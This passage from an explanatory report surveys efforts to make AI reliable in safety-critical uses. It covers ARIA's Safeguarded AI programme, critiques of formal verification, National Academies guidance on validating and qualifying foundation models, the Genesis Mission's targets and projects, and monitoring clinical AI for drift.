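With hourly steps and an *ε* of one in 10,000, this is 99.8% over a day but only 42% over a year. They suggest guaranteeing a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. They also recommend monitoring the world model during use and having a trustworthy backup ready in case the model proves wrong.

### ARIA's program in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has a program that aims to put these ideas into practice. The program has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its first director was Dalrymple. It originally had three parts: mathematical tools, specialized AI models that would use them, and applications. ARIA offered ten application teams a total of £5.4 million and planned a second round of £8.4 million (ARIA, 2024). The intended uses included energy networks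 and clinical trials.

ARIA has since cancelled much of this plan. In November 2025 it stopped the £18 million effort to develop specialized models and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million.

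Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). The program will start with secure software and move on to energy, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools mature. It is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for the later stages.

The first-round application projects are continuing to their planned end. *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate flexible electricity demand with many learning agents. Its team argues that grid operators have not adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The project closest to medicine, SAILS, concerns drug supply, not patient treatment. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains. ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners, but does not describe a running system with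 a proven guarantee.

Another possible demonstration, Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025, is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use. It would protect a grid from intruders but would not show that a neural network chooses safe settings for the grid.

ARIA attributes its change of plan to the speed of AI progress, not to failures in the energy or health projects. The change is therefore not evidence that such guarantees are impossible, but it delays the best test of whether they are practical.

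### Can a world model of a patient be accurate enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

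The human body is harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, which Dickson describes as perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even with a perfect simulator, doctors could not measure a patient in enough detail to set its initial state.

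The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model doesn't solve the problem because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They respond that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. That is a good answer, but they also argue, less convincingly, that accurate world models must be possible if AI becomes able to carry out dangerous plans reliably. Causing harm usually requires much less knowledge than ruling it out. For example, a person can poison a patient without understanding how every organ works.

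The best reply to Dickson's essay is that useful guarantees can be narrow. One reader noted that the original proposal includes machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a human body. Steve Omohundro, who has also proposed provably safe systems, argues in his reply that engineers should design systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify existing ones. The drug pump works this way, since its mechanical limit makes the proof easy.

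But this reply is somewhat less ambitious than the original proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues list a medical diagnosis agent among their examples, with a model of the human body as its world model and precise diagnosis as its specification. Dickson's objection fully applies to that example. Narrow guarantees suit pumps, protection systems and parts of the power grid, where engineers can state a limit and measure the few quantities that matter, but they are much less useful for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

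### Proof or statistical evidence

*Science of Safe AI* describes a trade-off between proof and statistics. A proof covers the worst case but is hard to obtain for large systems. A statistical guarantee is more practical, but it can miss rare events and may fail under distribution shift. The paper also warns that designing for an exaggerated worst case can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. In the pump example, the limit that protects one patient keeps another, whose clearance is 6 liters an hour, from ever reaching a concentration above 1.7. If the drug works only above 3, the second patient never gets an effective dose.

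A guarantee about the physical world usually combines proof with statistical evidence. The pump's proof assumes that clearance is never below 2. Suppose a hospital measures clearance in 3,000 representative patients and finds none below that value. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 patients has a clearance below 2. The guarantee is therefore statistical, even though it includes a proof.

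Testing the pump on 3,000 patients without an overdose would support the same figure, but the test results would no longer apply once developers retrained the network. The proof and the clearance measurements would still apply, because neither depends on the network. Both approaches fail if the hospital starts to admit more patients with kidney disease and nobody measures their clearance.

In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) consider it computationally intractable to verify a whole robot or vehicle system at once. They recommend proving properties of separate parts under stated assumptions, testing the system in realistic scenarios, and monitoring the assumptions during use. When an assumption fails, the system would switch to a simpler controller or ask a person for help. However, the monitor may itself rely on a learned model, whose errors then become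 part of the risk.

### Better components, better systems or new designs

The National Academies want both better models and better systems around them. They call for components that maintain a verified level of accuracy wherever they operate, but they expect learned components will never be perfect. That expectation makes improving the surrounding systems more urgent. A backup can reduce harm now, while a general method for verifying large networks may not arrive for years. Better components still matter, because a controller that often needs its backup puts more demands on it, and some tasks, such as open-ended medical advice, have no simple backup.

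In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that organizations have had to rearrange their work around unreliable AI, when the models themselves should change instead. He proposes that the US government spend $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic that people can inspect.

Explicit rules would make part of a system easier to verify. But a rule such as "never give this drug to a patient with kidney failure" can fail to protect a patient if a neural network has misread their records. Developers of a hybrid system would still need to measure how often the network is wrong, and would probably need a backup for when it is. Purdue's reactor project, which already combines fixed rules with neural networks, has the same weakness.

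ARIA's experience is also a warning about the timing of such an investment, because it gave up its specialized models after less than two years as general ones were catching up. Greater capability does not make general models reliable enough for a hospital or a power grid, so Carchidi's main complaint still stands. But a five-year program to design new models would have to show early that they fail less often than the general models available at that point.

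## Research programmes for national laboratories, energy and medicine

Researchers proposed these agendas for any safety-critical field, but governments often fund AI work by sector. In the US, much of the money for energy and laboratory science comes from the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, including those that house the NIF laser and the A-Lab. In 2023 and 2024, its workshops produced reports on research directions for AI. The Biden administration proposed an AI program for science, energy and security, but it never got past the planning stage, according to the Washington think tank IFP. The department now leads a much larger effort, the Genesis Mission.

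### Why the usual checks don't fit foundation models

The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), part of a separate report from the one that lists ten research gaps, considers how the Department of Energy could use foundation models. It concludes that the verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) methods for conventional simulations cannot be directly applied to these models, and no equivalent methods exist yet.

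One reason is that standard foundation models have no conservation laws built in. A conventional simulation of a reactor's cooling pipes solves equations that conserve mass. If 100 kilograms of water enter a junction each second, 100 must leave, and engineers can check that they do. A foundation model might predict 60 kilograms in one outgoing pipe and 43 in the other. Such errors can grow when each prediction becomes the input for the next. If a model adds 0.1% too much energy at every step, after 1,000 steps it will have multiplied the energy by

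1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

Foundation models can also be sensitive to the mesh, the set of small cells into which a simulation divides space. For many conventional codes, the error shrinks in a known way as the cells get smaller:

error ≈ *Ch*ᵖ

Here *h* is the width of a cell, *C* is a constant, and the numerical method determines *p*. If *p* is 2, halving the width should cut the error to a quarter, and a different result suggests a mistake in the code. Engineers have no such formula for a foundation model. A finer mesh may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the error can rise.

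Uncertainty is also harder to trace because one model may combine text, sensor readings, images and simulations. The National Academies want each prediction to come with a record of how much uncertainty each source contributed. Replacing a noisy sensor would help if most of the uncertainty came from it, but would make little difference if most came from unrealistic simulations.

A model that fits past data may still give bad advice. Suppose operators open a relief valve whenever pressure gets too high. A model trained on their records could learn that pressure tends to be high when the valve is open, and recommend closing the valve to lower the pressure. The committee therefore wants engineers to test models on simulated interventions as well as on historical records.

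Companies often keep their models' weights and training data secret. Engineers need the weights to use methods that put bounds on a network's outputs, and they need the training data to check whether it includes their test cases. The committee suggests starting from models with public weights and adapting them with the department's data.

It also recommends building models from parts that engineers can test separately. Some researchers use a learned component only for turbulence too fine for the mesh to resolve, and leave the rest of the calculation to a conventional solver. They can test the component on standard flows before adding it to the solver. Separate testing makes faults easier to locate, although parts that work separately can still fail together.

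### Getting the same answer twice

A foundation model can give different answers to the same question on different computers. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 1, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Large computers split a sum among many processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run.

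Two training runs can produce noticeably different models. Training normally starts from random weights, and rounding errors that are usually harmless on their own can accumulate over an enormous number of calculations. The fusion predictor's F1 score, for example, ranged from 0.10 to 0.61 across runs.

The National Academies propose a "reproducibility dossier" for each model, which would identify the exact data, software, hardware and random starting values so that another team could repeat the training. They also propose a "determinism budget", a limit on how much the results may differ between computers. For a model that predicts temperature, this might be a hundredth of a degree.

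Repeating a training run with the same random starting values shows that the records are complete, but not that the result is dependable. A team that repeated only the fusion run that scored 0.61 would have confirmed that score without discovering that other starting values gave much worse scores. Developers therefore also need to train with several starting values and report the spread of results.

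### Qualifying a model in stages

For high-consequence uses such as grid operation or fusion control, the committee recommends testing a model in stages:

1. **Simulator.** The model controls a detailed simulation of the equipment.
2. **Target hardware.** The model runs on the control computer that it will use in practice. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing.
3. **Shadow mode.** The model runs on live data without controlling anything.
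4. **Live use.** The model takes control, with a conventional controller ready to replace it.

Engineers set the acceptance criteria before testing. The model has to qualify again after any change to the data, model, controller or range of operating conditions.

Suppose a laboratory wants a model to control the batteries on its small power grid. Its engineers require every command within 50 milliseconds and no more than one voltage violation in 10,000 disturbances. The model also forecasts demand, and at least 88% of its 90% prediction intervals must contain the actual demand. All the results below are invented.

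In the simulator, the model handles 30,000 disturbances without a violation, which is just enough to meet the voltage criterion by the 3/*n* rule. But on the target hardware, one command in 2,000 takes 80 milliseconds. The engineers replace the model with a smaller, faster one and repeat the simulator tests, because the earlier results don't apply to the new model. It passes the first two stages and then spends three months in shadow mode, where 91% of its intervals contain the actual demand. The laboratory then lets it control the batteries.

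Six months later the laboratory switches on a new supercomputer. Over the next week, actual demand falls within only 131 of the model's 168 hourly intervals (78%), compared with an expected 151 or so. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although errors in neighboring hours tend to occur together. The engineers return the model to shadow mode, and the conventional controller takes over. They retrain the model on data that include the supercomputer and start again with the simulator.

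The committee allows a model that fails validation under some conditions to keep operating under others, or to give advice instead of commands. In the example, the laboratory could keep the old model in control whenever the supercomputer is off, provided that the model's intervals still meet the criterion at those times.

As in hospitals, shadow mode can test a model's predictions but not the effects of acting on them. The first two stages test the model's decisions, but only on a simulated grid. Live use is therefore the first test of how well the model controls a real grid. The laboratory could limit the risk by letting the model control only one battery at first.

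Frequent model updates are another difficulty. If qualification takes four months and a supplier replaces its model every three months, the newest version will never be qualified for live use. The laboratory would have to keep using an older version, which the supplier of a closed model may not allow.

### Different evidence for different uses

Not every model needs all of these tests. The National Academies suggest three tiers of acceptance criteria.

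| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Exploratory science | Repeatable results that are consistent with the laws of physics |
| Regulatory decisions | Full records of data and training, and validated estimates of uncertainty |
| Control of critical equipment | Guaranteed response times on the target hardware, tests of interventions, and documented fail-safe behavior |

A model's tier depends on how people use it, so the same model can move between tiers. A model that predicts the strength of new alloys belongs in the first tier while chemists use it to decide what to make. If an engineer copies one of its predictions into a reactor's license application, the model needs the evidence required for the second tier.

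The committee considers foundation models suitable now for exploratory science, surrogate modeling and advice. It recommends not using them for control, protection or licensing until the department has developed standards for reproducibility and for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). This seems right for closed models, which engineers can't examine, and for frequently updated models, which they can't test for long enough. It may be too cautious where a simple, independent system limits what a model can do, as at the PUR-1 research reactor.

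The committee also expects AI to increase the need for physical experiments, because scientists must test its predictions. If a model proposes ten times as many promising materials but laboratories can test no more than before, the number of discoveries will not rise tenfold.

### The Genesis Mission's targets

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 national challenges, from fusion energy to childhood cancer.

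The department wants decisions about the power grid, including planning, connecting new power stations and daily operation, to be 20 to 100 times faster. It also wants the cost and reliability of electricity to improve by at least 10%.

The fastest neural networks in Giraud's study far exceeded this speedup for one calculation, but a decision involves more than calculation. If calculation takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole decision becomes faster by a factor of

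1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Even if the calculation took no time, a 20-fold speedup would require everything else to fit into 5% of the present time, and a 100-fold speedup would require it to fit into 1%. Suppose engineers need 20 days to decide whether a wind farm can connect safely, and spend two of those days reviewing the results. Faster calculation alone can make the decision at most ten times as fast. For a 20-fold speedup, they would have to at least halve the review time or automate part of the review. A speed target without a limit on errors therefore gives them a reason to check less.

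The reliability target does not fill this gap, because it concerns the electricity supply, not the AI. It also needs a more exact definition. If it refers to hours without power, a customer who now loses power for five hours a year would lose it for 4.5. Detecting such a small change takes many outages. If outages were independent, a utility would need about 760 in one period and 10% fewer in the next for the difference to reach two standard deviations. Fallen branches and broken transformers might cause that many, but large blackouts are far too rare.

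The nuclear challenge, "Delivering Nuclear Energy That is Faster, Safer, Cheaper", has numerical targets for speed and cost (schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower) but none for safety. The department wants to use AI to design, license, build and operate reactors, with people involved throughout. This may conflict with the National Academies' advice to delay using AI in licensing, depending on how carefully people check the AI's work. The Canadian, UK and US regulators have warned that people may stop checking a system that is usually right. A limit on the errors remaining in a finished application would address this risk directly.

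The goals for autonomous laboratories are faster discovery, more data and more repeatable experiments. Better repeatability would be useful, but it would not have prevented the A-Lab's misidentifications. A better measure of success would be the share of claimed discoveries that an independent group confirms.

Some of the other challenges do include research on reliability. The particle accelerator challenge includes research on robust uncertainty quantification, and the underground energy challenge includes research on AI that can reason under extreme uncertainty. Neither has a numerical target for this research.

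### What the first projects study

The program had selected 297 projects by October 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) covers the first 278. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

Most Genesis Mission projects are small Phase I projects. *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Energy's call for applications, offered them $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. The largest of the first 278 projects is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. This is probably Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads and Penn State describes as the first of the larger Phase II awards. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) adds 12 more Phase II projects worth a total of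 $159 million. One will build a digital twin of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device, and another will develop AI to design and run particle accelerators autonomously.

A few projects are clearly about reliability. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) includes one at Johns Hopkins University on using AI to write verified physics code. Another, at the University of Arkansas, is on how well power-grid AI withstands deliberate attacks. Brookhaven leads a project that includes preparing particle-collider data for AI. According to DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI focused Genesis Mission* (2026), Lawrence Livermore is developing fast methods that estimate their own uncertainty when analyzing data from the Rubin Observatory in Chile.

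These projects could produce useful methods, but they cover only parts of the problem. Verified physics code could give engineers a trustworthy simulator for the first stage of qualification, though it would not verify a neural network tested in that simulator. Astronomers can check their uncertainty estimates against many observations, but a reactor operator has very few accidents to check against.

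Only two of the 37 projects on Brookhaven's list, those at Johns Hopkins and Arkansas, have titles mainly about software correctness or AI robustness. This is weak evidence about the whole program, because a fusion project may spend months on uncertainty without mentioning it in the title, and Brookhaven mostly works on physics.

Every Phase I team must also evaluate its own approach. According to Sandia Lab News (2026), the purpose is to test rigorously whether AI can speed up discovery, improve predictions or experiments, or lead to new insights. These tests measure the benefits of AI, and they will show how it fails only if the teams also look for rare, serious errors, which is hard to do in nine months.

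The schedule makes this harder. Under the call for applications, Phase I teams have until December 17, 2026 to apply for Phase II, less than five months after the department announced the first selections. They will have to apply before their nine-month projects end, so their applications will contain little evidence of how their models perform over time.

### Are there too many goals?

Before the first awards, IFP argued that the program had too many goals. The program then had 26 challenges and a plan for a shared platform of data, AI models, computers and automated laboratories. The executive order compares the program to the Manhattan Project, which IFP pointed out had a single goal. IFP recommended choosing a few priorities with measurable outcomes and cited the nuclear targets as a good example. It also noted that the call for applications listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched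 the 26 challenges.

The list has since grown to 33 challenges as other agencies have joined. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Darío Gil, the program's director, told Wilkinson that the program is a "decade-long endeavor" and that money limits its impact. Both chambers of Congress have rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, though a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to the program. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputed claims that the program is taking money from other research.

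More money alone would not make the goals clearer. IFP's criticism also applies to reliability, because a grid controller, a drug model and an automated laboratory fail in different ways and need separate acceptance criteria. But a broad program has an advantage if it develops methods that many projects can share, such as standard records of training data or tests for models on unfamiliar meshes. The National Academies recommended that the department lead this work.

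There are some signs of shared work. The program has a consortium of about 70 organizations. The consortium will support working groups on model validation and data standards, according to a Department of Energy presentation (2026). Gil has said the aim is to build an engine scientists can trust, not simply to deploy AI faster, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific*. He also told Wilkinson that preparing existing datasets for AI still requires a huge effort.

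Industry partners have promised $2.5 billion in support, including computing power and access to their models. This could help small teams do work they couldn't otherwise afford. But if the companies keep the models' weights secret, the teams will have trouble doing the verification that the National Academies recommend. Research on reliability would benefit if the agreements required companies to give evaluators access to the weights and keep old versions of the models available.

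### Medical models before and after deployment

Four of the 33 challenges concern health. In one, the Departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs plan to improve predictions of suicide, homelessness, frailty and chronic disease among veterans. The two departments have worked together since 2016 and trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of clinical text. They acknowledge that existing risk models are static and hard to validate across large and varied populations, and they plan to validate models continuously.

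Continuous validation is a sensible response to distribution shift, but a correct prediction can look like a false alarm if effective help, such as housing support for a veteran, prevents the predicted outcome. Sepsis alerts have the same problem.

The childhood cancer challenge has a more basic shortage of data. About 15,000 American children get cancer each year, and their cancers include hundreds of distinct diseases. If there were 300 equally common types, each would have only 50 new patients a year. A model that correctly predicted how 40 of those 50 would respond to treatment could have a true accuracy from about 67% to 89%. The program plans to let hospitals train models together without sharing patients' records, which would help combine scattered cases but would not increase the total number.

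ARPA-H's PRECISE-AI program, which concerns declines in clinical AI tools already in use, addresses reliability more directly than the Genesis health challenges.

Detecting a decline requires a balance between speed and false alarms. Suppose a hospital tests 20 AI tools every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Staff would have to investigate about

20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52

false alarms a year. To get only one a year, the hospital would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000 per test. But a test that strict takes longer to detect a real decline, or misses a small one.

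The right way to correct a model's errors depends on their cause. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, so that a reading of 18 becomes 2. A sepsis model that expects the old units will treat dangerous levels as normal and miss patients with sepsis. The best solution is to convert the units. Retraining on recent records might also restore accuracy, but if those records mix old and new units, the model may learn to ignore a useful test.

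Recalibrating a model's probabilities with a simple formula is much safer to automate than retraining the model. Recalibration can keep patients in the same order of risk, so much of the earlier evidence about the model still applies. Retraining can change that order and make the model worse for some patients even as its average performance improves.

Under the National Academies' rule for high-consequence systems, a retrained model would have to go through qualification again, including a final period in shadow mode. In the meantime, the hospital would have to choose between the declining model and no model. If the old model's sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 50%, keeping it may be better than having no alerts, but if it has started to rank the sickest patients as low-risk, turning it off is probably safer.
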